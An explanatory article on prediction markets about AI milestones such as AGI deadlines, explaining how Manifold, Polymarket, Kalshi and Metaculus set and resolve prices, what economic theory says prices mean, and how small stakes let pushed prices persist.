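# Prediction markets on AI milestones: how small stakes, distant dates and public comments shape the prices

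## What a prediction market on an AI milestone is

In a prediction market, people bet on whether an event will happen, and the price of a bet serves as an estimate of how likely the event is. Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that prices pool knowledge scattered across many people better than any central planner can. In 2007 a group of scholars including the Nobel laureates Kenneth Arrow and Daniel Kahneman argued that prediction markets could "substantially improve public and private decision-making", as the magazine Asterisk (2026) recounts. Most betting on these markets today is on sport, elections and cryptocurrency prices. A small part is on questions about artificial intelligence, such as which company will have the best model at the end of the year, whether artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive before some date, and whether AI will one day take over from humanity or wipe it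 out.

### A question about 2028

*Will we get AGI before 2028?*, a question on the site Manifold, is a typical case. It describes AGI as an AI that could in theory do any intellectual task a human can. The question comes out YES if someone creates such a system and announces it publicly before 1 January 2028, and betting closes in 2028. On 9 May 2026 the price was 15%, 305 people had traded, and about 150,000 mana, Manifold's play money, had changed hands.

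Traders buy and sell shares. *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, by the economists Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), gives the standard definition, in which a YES share pays 1 unit of currency if the event happens and nothing otherwise, and a NO share pays 1 unit if it does not happen. The price is the current cost of a YES share, a number between 0 and 1. At 15%, a YES share cost 0.15 mana and a NO share 0.85.

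Suppose a trader thinks AGI has a 25% chance of arriving in time. She values a YES share at 0.25 mana, so if the price is 0.15 she expects to gain 0.10. A sceptic who puts the chance at 5% values a NO share at 0.95, pays 0.85 and expects the same gain. Buying YES pushes the price up and buying NO pushes it down. On Manifold, a program adjusts the price by a fixed formula after every trade. Only someone whose estimate is exactly 15% has no reason to buy either side. This is the basic argument for reading the price as a probability.

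Traders can sell their shares before the market resolves, so a purchase is partly a bet on what other traders will pay later, as well as a bet on AGI. If news of a new model doubled the price to 0.30 within a month, the optimist could sell and roughly double her money, whatever happened in 2028.

On sites that take real money, the headline percentage is usually not what a buyer pays. Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?* listed one possible answer at a 65.5% chance, with YES shares on sale at 68.3 cents and NO shares at 37.3 cents. Buying one of each would cost $1.056 and return $1. The 65.5% is the midpoint between the 68.3 cents that a buyer of YES pays and the 62.7 cents that a seller can get ($1 less the cost of a NO share). The gap between the percentage and the price matters most for unlikely outcomes. On the same page, a YES share in an answer with a 7% chance cost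 11.1 cents.

Resolution is the decision that a question's answer is YES or NO under its written criteria. This is difficult for AGI. The 2028 question requires a public announcement but does not specify who has to make it. Revell (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*, reported in September that the head of the chip maker Nvidia had declared that AGI had arrived after OpenAI unveiled its model GPT-6 Astra. A moderator's note of November 2025 ties the question to another one on Manifold, about the year in which AGI arrives. If that question resolves NO for the relevant year and every earlier one, this one also resolves NO. If it resolves YES, the moderators "dig into the nitty gritty", so people who buy shares are betting on the moderators' judgement as well as on the technology.

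The horizon of a question is the time left until it resolves and the winners collect. On 9 May 2026, the 2028 question had a horizon of nearly twenty months.

Probabilities are well calibrated when they match how often the events happen, so about 70% of all events priced at 70% should occur. Calibration can't be judged from a single question. Rasooly and Rozzi found Manifold's markets "remarkably well-calibrated", which is encouraging, but such a check can only use questions that have already resolved, which excludes those about AGI in 2028 or 2040.

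### The platforms

Anyone can write a question on Manifold, and Asterisk notes that no real-money platform allows this. Manifold's *Why does creating a market cost M$?* explains that the author pays a fee in mana, which goes into the pool that lets users trade with one another. The author usually decides the outcome too, but some leave that to an outside body. For example, the inventor Ray Kurzweil has bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a machine will pass a Turing test by 2029. In this test, judges chat with hidden people and machines and try to tell them apart. Manifold's *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?* resolves YES only if the Long Now Foundation, a non-profit, announces that Kurzweil has won.

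Traders cannot turn mana into cash. In September 2025, Manifold's *FAQ* said they could donate it to charity at 100 mana to the dollar. At that rate, all the trading on the 2028 question came to about $1,500. Manifold acknowledges that traders mostly compete for prestige. *Play Money And Reputation Systems*, a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, describes play money as "a reputation system in disguise".

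Writing a question is so easy that the site also has many that hardly anyone trades. On 9 May 2026, Manifold's *Will AI achieve AGI (Artificial General Intelligence) by 2030?* stood at 50%, with ten traders and 291 mana, less than $3 at the charity rate. The question has careful criteria and its probability is displayed in large type, but that probability carries almost no information.

Manifold puts the comment thread directly below the question and mixes trades into it. The thread under *Will we get AGI before 2029?* includes both a notice that someone had bought 10 mana of NO and an argument about how long it would take to get from AGI to superintelligence.

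Polymarket opened in 2020, takes real money, and handled about $7 billion of trades in 2024. The company chooses the questions. Its main AGI market, *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI before 2027?*, depends on a statement by OpenAI or its official representative. A winning share pays $1. Polymarket's help page *How Are Prediction Markets Resolved?* explains that to settle a market, someone proposes an outcome and puts up a bond, which they lose if the proposal fails. The proposal stands if nobody challenges it within two hours. According to Polymarket Guide's *What is UMA?*, disputed proposals go to a vote among holders of UMA, who can choose yes, no, 50-50 or too early. UMA is the token of the outside protocol that Polymarket uses to settle disputes. The vote is supposed to follow the market's detailed rules, which Polymarket warns traders to read because the title only describes the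 question.

Kalshi, which opened in 2021, also takes real money and has operated in the US under US regulators. When Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* compared the two exchanges in January 2026, sport made up 81% of Kalshi's monthly volume and 37% of Polymarket's. Kalshi writes its own questions and names the source that will settle each one. For *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?*, a Kalshi market carried by the crypto wallet Solflare, the source is OpenAI. For a market about which company will have the best AI at the end of 2026, the source is LM Arena, a public leaderboard where visitors vote between two anonymous answers.

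That second market had drawn over $8.7 million by mid-August, according to *Mercado de previsão sobre quem vai dominar a IA em 2026* (2026), a guide in Lance!, a Brazilian sports paper. Polymarket's question on an AGI announcement had drawn $68,632 by mid-May.

Both AGI markets depend on an announcement by OpenAI because an announcement is easy to check. Huang's declaration would not by itself settle either of them. Relying on an announcement means the markets are not quite about AGI. OpenAI could build AGI without saying so, or announce it too early, so traders have to weigh the company's motives as well as its engineering. Both sites let users post comments alongside their markets.

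Metaculus users enter a probability or a spread of dates instead of buying shares or placing bets. The site scores their forecasts and tracks their record, so their reputation is at stake. It combines the forecasts into a community prediction using a model that weights users differently, as AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Prediction Markets* describes. Users can propose questions, which the site reviews before publication, and the site's administrators decide the outcomes. Barnett (2020), in *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, asked about the Kurzweil bet. By October 2025, the question had 525 forecasters, 111 comments and a community prediction of 85%. That figure is not a price, because users who think it is too high cannot buy NO shares.

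### Deadlines, dates and takeover

A milestone question is about whether, or when, AI will reach a stated capability. Most set a deadline, and questions with different deadlines together give a rough timetable. On 3 April 2026, Kalshi's market gave a 15% chance of an AGI announcement before 2027, 26% before 2028 and 44% before 2030. The differences imply an 11% chance of an announcement during 2027 and an 18% chance of one during 2028 or 2029.

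Other milestone questions ask for a date. On Manifold's *AGI When?* about 1,100 people have bet on the year in which an AI will be able to pass a long and adversarial Turing test. The site condenses their bets into an expected year (2046, on 9 May 2026), which is the average of the years weighted by their probabilities. It can differ widely from the median, the year by which the event is as likely as not to have happened. One trader noticed the difference when the page showed 2031 although the probabilities for 2025 to 2029 added up to 62%, which put the median in 2029 at the latest. Traders treat the last answer, 2049, as "2049 or later", though several asked in the comments whether that was right. Metaculus (2022) has a similar date question that stays open until 2100.

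Takeover questions are about whether AI will seize control from humanity or wipe it out. Like deadline questions, they can have a criterion and a closing date, but a YES outcome could remove the people who would have to resolve the question and pay the winners, or the winners themselves.

### Why anyone wants a price

In a prediction market, bettors who are wrong pay those who are right, whereas people who answer a survey lose nothing by being wrong. This gives people who know little a reason to stay out and people who know more a reason to stake more. A survey also becomes outdated, while a market price moves as soon as somebody trades on the news. When the Iran war escalated in March 2026, Polymarket's odds of inflation at or above 2.8% rose past 90%, and Asterisk contrasts this with the updates professional economists produce months later.

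Rasooly and Rozzi cite several earlier studies in which market prices predicted outcomes at least as well as alternatives such as expert polls. The Information, a technology news site, has suggested that bets on AI may indicate when people who follow the field closely expect AGI. The Asterisk contributor built Google's current internal prediction market and considers himself an optimist about prediction markets. He found dozens of AI markets on Polymarket and Kalshi, with $25 million in volume on the question of which laboratories will have the top models on given dates, but judged the markets too poor in quality to help anyone make a decision.

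A market on an AI milestone also differs from one on an election in ways that affect its price. The stakes are often small, so a modest trade can move the price and nobody gains much by moving it back. Rasooly and Rozzi randomly pushed Manifold prices up or down by five percentage points and could still see the effect sixty days later. The dates are distant, and a reader of Astral Codex Ten remarked that it isn't worth locking up money for ten years. People who bet correctly on extinction could never collect, and AI Impacts points out that this may also weaken ordinary questions about human-level AI, because many people believe such an AI might lead to extinction. Traders also talk to one another in the comment thread, which can spread a good argument or a shared mistake, so 305 traders may hold far fewer than 305 independent opinions.

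## How bets become a price, and whose beliefs it reflects

Traders on Manifold deal with an automated market maker, a program that holds a pool of YES and NO shares and always offers a price, so a trader who wants to buy shares does not have to find a seller. The program follows a formula called the constant product rule, which Rasooly and Rozzi set out.

### The constant product rule

Write y for the number of YES shares in the pool and n for the number of NO shares. The price of a YES share is

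n / (n + y)

so YES gets dearer as the pool runs short of YES shares. If the pool holds 1,000 of each, the price is 50%. A price of 15%, as on the 2028 question, corresponds to 17 YES shares for every 3 NO shares.

Suppose a trader spends 50 mana on YES when the pool holds 1,000 of each. The program first turns her 50 mana into 50 YES shares and 50 NO shares. It runs no risk in doing so, because exactly one share in each pair will pay 1 mana. The pool now holds 1,050 of each. Before the trade, the two reserves multiplied to 1,000,000, and the program hands over as many YES shares as it takes to bring the product back to that number. With 1,050 NO shares in the pool, it keeps 1,000,000 / 1,050, or about 952.4, YES shares and gives the trader the other 97.6. In general, a spend of x buys

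x(n + x + y) / (n + x)

YES shares. The new price is 1,050 / (1,050 + 952.4), or about 52.4%.

The trader paid an average of 0.512 mana per share, between the old price and the new one. A second trader who then spent 50 mana on YES would get only 93.3 shares and would raise the price to 54.8%. The price approaches 100% as purchases grow but never reaches it, because the pool never runs out of YES shares.

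The pool takes the other side of every bet. If the question resolves YES after the first trade, the pool is worth 952.4 mana, and the 47.6 mana it has lost since the start are the trader's profit. If it resolves NO, the pool keeps her 50 mana. The fee that the question's author paid into the pool covers such losses, so a well-informed trader can make money even if nobody else bets against her.

Rasooly and Rozzi prove that under this rule even people who dislike risk will buy at least a few shares whenever their estimate differs from the price, because a small enough bet adds almost no risk and still has a positive expected gain. How many shares they buy depends on how much money they have and how much risk they will accept. A trader who is certain of YES but has only 50 mana raises the price from 50% to 52.4%. A rich trader who doesn't mind risk and puts the probability at 52.4% raises it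 by the same amount, so nobody can tell from the price which of them traded.

### Order books and Hanson's scoring rule

Polymarket instead uses an order book, where traders post offers and a trade happens only when two offers match. *The Anatomy of Polymarket* (Tsang and Yang, 2026) describes how the exchange creates shares. If one trader offers 70 cents for a YES share and another offers 30 cents for a NO share, the exchange locks up the combined dollar and issues one share to each. When two holders of opposite shares both want to sell, the exchange can cancel the pair and split the dollar between them.

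Anyone can also create a pair by paying in a dollar, or cash in a pair for a dollar. Traders can therefore profit by creating and selling pairs when YES and NO together sell for more than a dollar, or by buying pairs and cashing them in when they cost less. This keeps the two prices adding up to about $1, but only to within the gap between buying and selling offers. In the market on Anthropic's valuation, a pair cost more than a dollar to buy and would have sold for only 94.4 cents, so neither trade would have made a profit.

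An order book needs both buyers and sellers, and it shows no price if nobody has posted an offer. Manifold's program keeps quoting its starting price even for a question nobody has looked at.

The economist Robin Hanson designed another formula for automated market makers in 2002, the logarithmic market scoring rule. If traders have bought a net total of Y YES shares and N NO shares, the price of YES is

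e^(Y/b) / (e^(Y/b) + e^(N/b))

where b is a constant that the operator chooses. The larger b is, the less each purchase moves the price. A trader who moves the price from p to r, and keeps her shares, ends up with a gain of b × ln(r/p) if the answer is YES and b × ln((1 − r)/(1 − p)) if it is NO (a negative number is a loss). The rule therefore pays each trader for the amount by which she improved on the forecast she found, and a trader with enough money and no fear of risk expects to gain most by moving the price exactly to her own estimate. Starting from 50%, the operator can lose at most b × ln 2. Setting b at about 1,443 caps the loss at 1,000 mana, the same as for the pool above. A spend of 50 mana then buys 98.3 shares and moves the price to 51.7%.

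*Crowd Prediction Systems* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2016) compared Hanson's rule with an order book in a randomised experiment with more than 1,300 forecasters and 147 questions. The market using Hanson's rule was more accurate.

### When the price is an average belief

Whether a price reflects the traders' average opinion, as people often assume, depends on how much each trader stakes. Economists have worked out two cases, with very different results.

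Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, start with traders who have log utility, which means that their satisfaction rises with the logarithm of their wealth. For such people, doubling their money is worth the same whether they are rich or poor, and losing everything is infinitely bad, so they never bet all they have unless they are certain. If the price is p, a trader with wealth w and belief q buys

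w(q − p) / (p(1 − p))

A trader buys YES shares if her belief is above the price and NO shares if it is below. The number she buys is proportional to her wealth and to the gap between her belief and the price. In equilibrium, traders buy as many YES shares as NO shares, so the gaps, each multiplied by the trader's wealth, must add up to zero. This happens only when the price equals the mean belief weighted by wealth. Gjerstad reached the same result independently in *Risk Aversion, Beliefs, and Prediction Market Equilibrium* (2005).

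If three traders believe the probability of AGI by some date is 10%, 30% and 80%, and have 100, 100 and 800 mana respectively, the price is (100 × 10% + 100 × 30% + 800 × 80%) / 1,000, or 68%. The unweighted average of their beliefs is 40%. At 68%, the trader with 800 mana spends 300 mana on about 441 YES shares, and the other two together spend about 141 mana on the same number of NO shares.

In *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets*, Manski (2005) considers risk-neutral traders, who care only about expected gain, so each bets their whole budget on whichever side looks underpriced. When the price is 30%, a trader who believes the probability is 31% buys as many YES shares as one with the same budget who believes it is 99%.

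The price equals the share of money bet on YES. At 30%, a YES share costs 0.30 and a NO share costs 0.70. Traders must buy equal numbers of each, so 30% of the money is on YES and 70% is on NO. A price of 30% therefore means that 30% of the money belongs to people who believe the probability is above 30%, but their estimates could be anywhere above it.

The mean belief could then be anywhere between 9% and 51%. At the low extreme, the people with 70% of the money think the event is impossible, and the rest put its probability just above 30%. The mean is 0.3 × 30%, or 9%. At the high extreme, the NO side puts the probability just below 30%, and the YES side is certain the event will happen. The mean is then 0.7 × 30% + 0.3 × 100%, or 51%. In general, a price p implies only that the mean belief is between p² and 2p − p². For the 15% on the 2028 question, the range would be from about 2% to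 28%.

The same three traders show how much the assumption about risk matters.

| Wealth of the traders who believe 10%, 30% and 80% | Plain mean belief | Price with log utility | Price with risk-neutral traders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100, 100 and 100 | 40% | 40% | 33% |
| 100, 100 and 800 | 40% | 68% | 80% |

Both papers assume that traders take the price as given, have fixed beliefs and bet only because they disagree. In both, beliefs weighted by money affect the price. The results differ because a trader with log utility bets in exact proportion to how much she disagrees, so the price reflects the strength of her opinion, while a trader in Manski's model does not bet more when she disagrees more. Manski concludes that the price generally depends on how beliefs, budgets and attitudes to risk are combined across traders, and that calling it a "market probability" is loose talk.

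Wolfers and Zitzewitz reply that his is the worst case. They simulated traders with many different attitudes to risk and found that if beliefs were spread over a range of ten percentage points, the price usually came within about a point of the mean belief. Traders more cautious than those with log utility pushed the price away from 50%, because only people who strongly disagreed with it bet much, and less cautious traders pulled it towards 50%. They also tested their model on a free contest in which about 1,320 people per game stated probabilities for American football results. Real-money prices on the same games were close to the average stated belief but slightly further from 50%, which is consistent with cautious traders. The contestants and bettors were different people, so the evidence is indirect, but it is hard to reconcile with a market of traders who stake everything.

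Mantovani and Filippin, in *When do prediction markets return average beliefs?* (2026), tested directly whether traders' attitudes to risk affect prices. In a laboratory, 440 people traded in groups of eleven. A computer picked one of four urns containing 47, 49, 51 or 53 blue marbles out of 100, and a share paid out if most of the marbles were blue. Each trader received a different hint, within five of the true number. A hint of 45 or less proved that blue was in the minority, and a hint of 50 was worthless. The researchers had measured everyone's attitude to risk beforehand and put cautious and bold traders in separate markets. In theory, prices in the two kinds of market should have differed by about 15 points for the urns with 47 and 53 blue marbles. The researchers found no significant difference. The experiment could reliably detect only large effects, but the predicted effect was large.

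When traders could see one another's offers and trades, as in an order book, the closing price was statistically indistinguishable from the average of the beliefs their hints justified. When traders submitted sealed orders, the price stayed closer to 50%. This supports reading a price as an average belief, though not for the reason the theory gives.

Prices on AGI questions are harder to interpret than prices on football or urns. Wolfers and Zitzewitz warn that prices are less reliable as averages of traders' beliefs when those beliefs are widely spread, especially when they fall into two camps. If half the traders on a question think AGI is nearly certain by the deadline and half think it is nearly impossible, the price depends heavily on how boldly each camp bets.

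They also warn about prices near 0 or 1, which matters for questions about AI takeover. Manski calls such prices very informative because his range for the mean belief is narrow there. At a price of 2%, the mean belief lies between 0.04% and just under 4%. But the top of that range is about a hundred times the bottom, which is wide for someone trying to tell whether traders consider extinction a remote possibility or a serious risk.

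Weighting opinions by wealth may be an advantage on ordinary questions. Wolfers and Zitzewitz suggest that if accurate traders grow richer over time, their opinions deserve the extra weight. On AI questions, however, traders may have made their money through skill at something else, such as predicting elections. Someone who buys NO on every AGI deadline also wins each time until AGI arrives. A long run of such wins would increase her weight in the price whether she had good reasons for her scepticism or just happened to bet on early deadlines. Wealth also affects the price only to the extent that traders are willing to tie it up until a distant date.

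### Whether a skilled minority sets the price

The models above treat every belief alike, whether it comes from years of study or a headline. Another explanation of why prices are often accurate, the marginal-trader hypothesis, is that a small group of active, unbiased traders corrects everyone else's mistakes. Forsythe and colleagues proposed it in 1992 to explain why a small election market at the University of Iowa did well even though its traders were a narrow group with ordinary biases.

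In *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets*, Crane and Strumpf (2026) studied trading on the 2024 American election using anonymised records from Kalshi. The traders were not representative of the electorate, as 86% were male and half were under 30. People who made a single trade put 73% of their money on Kamala Harris. But those with more than 100 trades accounted for 93% of the volume, and which way they bet was unrelated to how their home areas voted.

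Crane and Strumpf found that, over the final month, Kalshi's prices for the presidency were more accurate than all three poll-based statistical models they compared them with. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 or 0), so lower is better. Kalshi scored 0.185 and the models between 0.241 and 0.252. But the models gave Donald Trump a chance close to 50% and the markets put it a few points higher, and a single election cannot show which probability was better. The finding about who traded, and in which direction, does not depend on the election result.

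Kalshi did worse in elections for the House of Representatives. Its contracts on 24 House districts attracted only $236,000, and the poll-based model of the website FiveThirtyEight beat them by 0.192 to 0.241. The contracts had existed for only six days, so this may have been bad luck, but Crane and Strumpf note that it fits the hypothesis that skilled traders have little reason to trade when there is little money to win. By mid-May, Polymarket's question on whether OpenAI will announce AGI had attracted less than a third as much money as the House contracts.

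Crane and Strumpf also studied PredictIt, an exchange that limited each trader to $850 per contract. In 2016, registered Democrats there put 36% of their shares on Trump, and registered Republicans put 58%. They attribute this gap to the limit, which stopped people who trade for profit from dominating the market. A simpler reason for part of the contrast with Kalshi may be that Crane and Strumpf knew the registered party of individual PredictIt traders but had to infer Kalshi traders' politics from zip codes, which would obscure any link between politics and bets.

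On Polymarket, every trade is public, so researchers can see who makes money. A team including Roberto Gomez-Cram of London Business School examined 1.7 million accounts and $13.7 billion of trading from 2023 to 2025. Gomez-Cram explains in *How are prediction markets like Polymarket more accurate than Wall Street analysts?* that about 3% of accounts made persistent profits and caused most of the movement in prices towards the eventual outcome. Their trades predicted both later prices and final results. The majority of accounts produced most of the trading volume without making prices more accurate, and their losses paid for the minority's gains. According to LeCompte, in *Wisdom of a Few?*, 44% of the traders whom the study classed as skilled remained skilled in data the researchers had not used to identify them.

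Akey, Grégoire and colleagues (2026), in *Who Wins and Who Loses in Prediction Markets?*, are more doubtful about skill. They analysed 588 million Polymarket trades worth $67 billion and found that among users who made money, the top 1% took 76.5% of the profits. The winners tended to post offers and wait for others to accept them, while the losers tended to accept offers already posted. People who did well one month did only modestly better than others the next, and the researchers caution that even this difference may result from how the sample was selected. They think insider trading is unlikely to explain the largest winners' profits.

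Both studies found that profits are concentrated, but concentration alone does not show that the winners knew more about the world. Someone who offers to buy at 62 cents and sell at 68 can earn the difference without any opinion on the question. The finding that skilled accounts' trades predicted final outcomes is better evidence of knowledge, but nobody can yet reproduce it for markets on AGI by 2028 or 2040.

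Prices still depend on the crowd as well as the minority. Brown and Yang studied betting on the Queen's Club tennis championships in London in *The Wisdom of Large and Small Crowds*. The championships clash with a major football tournament every other year, and in those years fewer people bet on the tennis and prices became significantly less informative. One explanation that fits the Polymarket results is that informed traders make less money from knowing more when there are fewer casual bettors to bet against.

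The hypothesis can work on AI questions only if a minority of traders are better informed and know it. Elections and sport regularly produce results that separate good traders from bad ones. Some AI questions do too, such as which company will lead a public ranking at the end of the month. Someone who does well on these may understand release schedules and voting patterns on the ranking, but that knowledge may help little in judging when AGI will arrive. AI researchers, economists and people with good records in forecasting politics could all claim to be the experts on AGI timing, and only the outcome could show who was right.

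If a trader profits by selling before an AGI question resolves, that is a sign that they understand the other traders. It is a sign of insight into AI only if the price moved towards the truth, which nobody can check yet.

Knowledge also has no effect on the price unless someone who has it trades. *Crowds Believe in You* (2026), a study of markets on whether people will achieve their personal goals, points out that a distortion can survive if few informed traders are willing to bet against it. Wolfers and Zitzewitz make a similar point about people who bet for fun. If these traders all hold the same view, the price settles at that view. If enthusiasm draws more of them to one side, as with fans who back the Boston Red Sox, someone has to care enough about profit to take the other side. An engineer with inside knowledge may not bother to trade on a play-money AGI question.

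### Learning from the price

Traders see the price before they bet, and a sensible trader might treat it as evidence. If she thought the probability was 40% but the price is 15%, with thousands of mana bet, she might suspect that other people know something she doesn't. The explanation so far has left this out by assuming that traders arrive with an opinion and keep it.

Manski shows that some learning of this kind does not change the price. If every trader moves her belief part of the way towards the price, each belief stays on the same side of it, so risk-neutral traders make the same bets as before.

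With log utility, the price depends on who learns from it. If all traders move their beliefs the same fraction of the way towards the price, they bet less but the price doesn't change. If only the rich trader in the earlier example revises her belief, moving halfway from 80% towards the price, the price falls from 68% to 60%, just as it would if she had lost half her wealth. People who refuse to learn from the price therefore gain influence over it. This is bad unless they refuse because they know more.

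Mantovani and Filippin asked their laboratory traders for their beliefs before and after each round of trading. Before trading, the answers were close to what the hints justified. Afterwards, they had shifted towards the price, largely regardless of the truth, and on average traders were less well informed than before. The effect was clearest among traders whose hints proved whether the share would pay. In the markets with visible offers, those with proof that it would pay nothing put the probability of a payout at 4% before trading and 13% afterwards, while those with proof that it would pay went from 98% to 90%.

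Traders with different hints also came to agree more. The variance between their beliefs fell by 25% for the urns with 47 and 53 blue marbles and by 21% for the other two. Further trading would therefore probably not have brought prices all the way to the true value, because the traders who could have moved them there had become less confident. In 22% of the rounds with visible offers, the final price was on the wrong side of 50%.

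The same habit can preserve a mistake. In Rasooly and Rozzi's model, a random push to the price can last because later traders treat it as information. This may partly explain why the researchers could still detect their own pushes on Manifold after sixty days.

People who bet on AI have years to read and think, whereas the laboratory traders spent three minutes on a question about marbles. But over those years they also see the price, and may move their own estimates toward it. An election trader who does this learns within months whether she was wrong to abandon her own estimate, and can be more stubborn next time. A trader on *AGI When?*, whose answers run to 2049, may not find out for decades. If a survey of traders on the 2028 question found an average estimate close to 15%, it would only weakly confirm the price, since many of them may have taken their figure from it.

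## What small stakes do to the price

Moving the price of a small Manifold question by five percentage points costs about a dollar. The constant product rule gives the exact amount. To raise the price to r, a buyer has to bring the number of NO shares in the pool up to

√(y × n) × √(r / (1 − r))

where y and n are the numbers of YES and NO shares in the pool before she trades. Each mana she spends adds one NO share, so her cost is this number minus n. If the pool holds 1,000 of each, going from 50% to 55% takes it to about 1,106 NO shares and costs 106 mana. In the winter of 2023–24, 100 mana cost a dollar, so the move cost $1.06. If the pool holds 100 of each, 11 mana is enough.

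### What correcting an error pays

Suppose the right probability is 50%. A second trader can restore the price by spending 95 mana on NO shares. She gets 201 shares worth half a mana each on average, so she risks 95 mana for an expected profit of about 5 mana, or five cents. The pool ends up where it began, so her expected gain equals the first trader's expected loss.

A trader who disagrees with the market price probably won't move it all the way to her own estimate. If she has log utility, 100 mana in total and thinks the probability is 50%, she would spend only about 8 mana on NO at a price of 55%. This would lower the price to about 54.5% and earn her just under 1 mana on average. With 1,000 mana, she would spend 47 and lower the price to 52.5%.

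When the price is close to zero, raising it costs much less than lowering it again. Suppose a question opened at 50% with 1,000 shares each of YES and NO, and has since fallen to 2%. Someone can push it up to 7% for 131 mana, because YES shares are cheap. Pushing it back down to 2% costs 3,355 mana, because NO shares cost 0.93 to 0.98 mana each.

| Push, if the starting price was right | Cost of the push (mana) | Cost of reversing it (mana) | Expected profit from reversing it (mana) |
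|---|---|---|---|
| 50% to 55%, pool of 100 each | 11 | 10 | 0.5 |
| 50% to 55%, pool of 1,000 each | 106 | 95 | 5 |
| 2% to 7%, pool that opened with 1,000 each | 131 | 3,355 | 62 |

On the last question, a trader who corrects the price ties up about $34 for an expected profit of 62 cents. Traders who already hold YES shares can also lower the price by selling them, but few people are likely to hold many shares in something they consider a 2% chance. A low price on a thinly traded question is therefore easy to inflate, and bringing it back down takes a lot of money relative to the expected profit.

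Five cents may be too little to interest a person, but much of the trading on Manifold comes from bots, automated programs that look for mispriced questions and trade even for small profits. But a bot can't detect that 55% is wrong without something to compare it with, and many questions have no such comparison.

### The experiment on 817 markets

Rasooly and Rozzi measured how long such errors last. Between December 2023 and April 2024, they randomly assigned 817 Manifold markets to three groups. In one group they bought enough YES to raise each price by five points, in another they bought enough NO to lower it by five points, and they left the third alone. They recorded every price hourly for 30 days and once more after 60 days. AI was the most common subject, with 103 markets.

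Most of the markets were small. On average, 27 people had traded in each, and 1,879 mana (about $19) had changed hands. The researchers left out markets with fewer than ten traders and those where a five-point move would have cost more than 200 mana. At a price of 50%, the second rule excludes pools with more than about 1,900 shares of each kind.

Right after the trades, the average prices in the two pushed groups were 10 points apart. The gap shrank by a quarter in the first week, to 7.5 points, and then more slowly, to 6.9 after 30 days and 5.6 after 60. The 60-day figure is the least certain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 3 to 8 points, but it is clearly above zero.

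By then 46 of the markets had resolved, and the push made no detectable difference in those, since a resolved price generally ends near 0% or 100% regardless of earlier pushes. In the other 771, prices that the researchers had pushed up were still about 3.3 points above those they had left alone, and prices they had pushed down were 2.6 points below, a gap of 5.9 points between the two groups.

This was a surprise, because Wolfers and Zitzewitz had concluded in a 2004 survey of the evidence that attempts at manipulation hardly affect prices except for a short time. The economist Colin Camerer had tried something similar at racetracks in the 1990s. He placed bets on randomly chosen horses and cancelled them about 12 minutes later, and the effect on the odds disappeared within around 20 minutes. Rasooly and Rozzi suggest that it faded because racegoers see so many races that they broadly agree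 on what the odds should be, and because the result is only minutes away. Traders on AGI questions have no such experience to draw on, and they don't get a result within minutes.

The pushes faded faster in some markets than in others. The table shows the gap after one week, which averaged 7.5 points across all markets. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the characteristic had no effect.

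| Characteristic of the market | Gap if yes (points) | Gap if no (points) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody had traded in the previous 24 hours | 4.9 | 8.1 | 0.04 |
| Also a question on Metaculus | 5.3 | 7.7 | 0.10 |
| Number of traders at or above the median | 6.7 | 8.3 | 0.06 |
| Total volume at or above the median | 6.9 | 8.1 | 0.19 |

All the differences, including a similar one for the number of comments, are in the direction that Rasooly and Rozzi predicted, but only the one for recent trading is statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The researchers could not assign these characteristics at random either, so busy markets may recover faster for some other reason, such as having questions that are easier to judge. Even in the quarter of markets with the most traders, an average of 56 each, prices recovered only 37% of the way in a week.

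Prices recovered 47% of the way in a week in markets whose question was also on Metaculus, compared with 23% elsewhere. A trader who can look up a separate forecast has less need to treat the Manifold price as evidence. Only about 9% of the sample was on Metaculus, so the estimate is rough. If it holds, an AGI question with a close equivalent on Metaculus should be harder to distort than one that exists only on Manifold.

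Prices can be well calibrated overall and still contain errors of this size. If some are a few points too high and others a few points too low, questions priced at 40% can still resolve YES about 40% of the time, but a reader who looks up a single question may see a price that is off by a few points.

### Why the recovery stops halfway

Rasooly and Rozzi simulated a market to see how the price should move after someone pushes it. The market has eleven traders with log utility and 100 mana each, whose beliefs run from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points. They trade against a pool of 1,000 shares of each kind until the price settles at 50%. An outsider then pushes the price to 55%, and the traders adjust their holdings one at a time in random order. On average over 10,000 runs, the price moves only about 40% of the way back to 50%.

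In this version, nobody learns anything from the price. The price stops recovering because the outsider keeps her shares, which has the same effect as adding a permanent optimist to the market. The other traders respond by buying more NO or holding less YES, but each further bet adds more risk for a smaller expected gain.

With 61 traders instead of eleven, the price recovers 82% of the way, because the traders have more money to set against the outsider's. With eleven traders who all believe 50%, it recovers 52%. The push lasts longer when traders learn from the price. If they move their beliefs four fifths of the way towards the current price, the price recovers only 16% of the way, and if they adopt the price as their own belief, it doesn't recover at all.

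The experiment did not test long-dated AI questions, such as those about AGI by 2028 or 2040. Rasooly and Rozzi excluded every market that would resolve after 2025, reasoning that longer-running markets are less typical of other platforms and may be relatively easy to manipulate. The 103 AI markets therefore covered events at most two years away.

In the simulation, prices recover more slowly when traders disagree widely and have little except one another's opinions to go on, and both are true of traders on AGI. But the largest AGI questions have far more traders than the average market in the experiment. By May 2026, the 2028 question had passed the largest figures in the sample, 300 traders and 56,485 mana, so a five-point push there might well fade faster than the experimental average. The question on AGI by 2030 had only ten traders, which would just have met the experiment's minimum.

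### The same test with dollars

In September 2024, Manifold introduced markets in a second currency, Sweepcash, which users could exchange for dollars at about one to one. The pricing formula and the website were the same, so Rasooly and Rozzi could change the currency while keeping almost everything else constant. From December 2024 to February 2025, they pushed the prices in 110 of these markets up or down by four points. There were too few markets to have a control group this time. The average push cost $15.72, and the most expensive cost $175.

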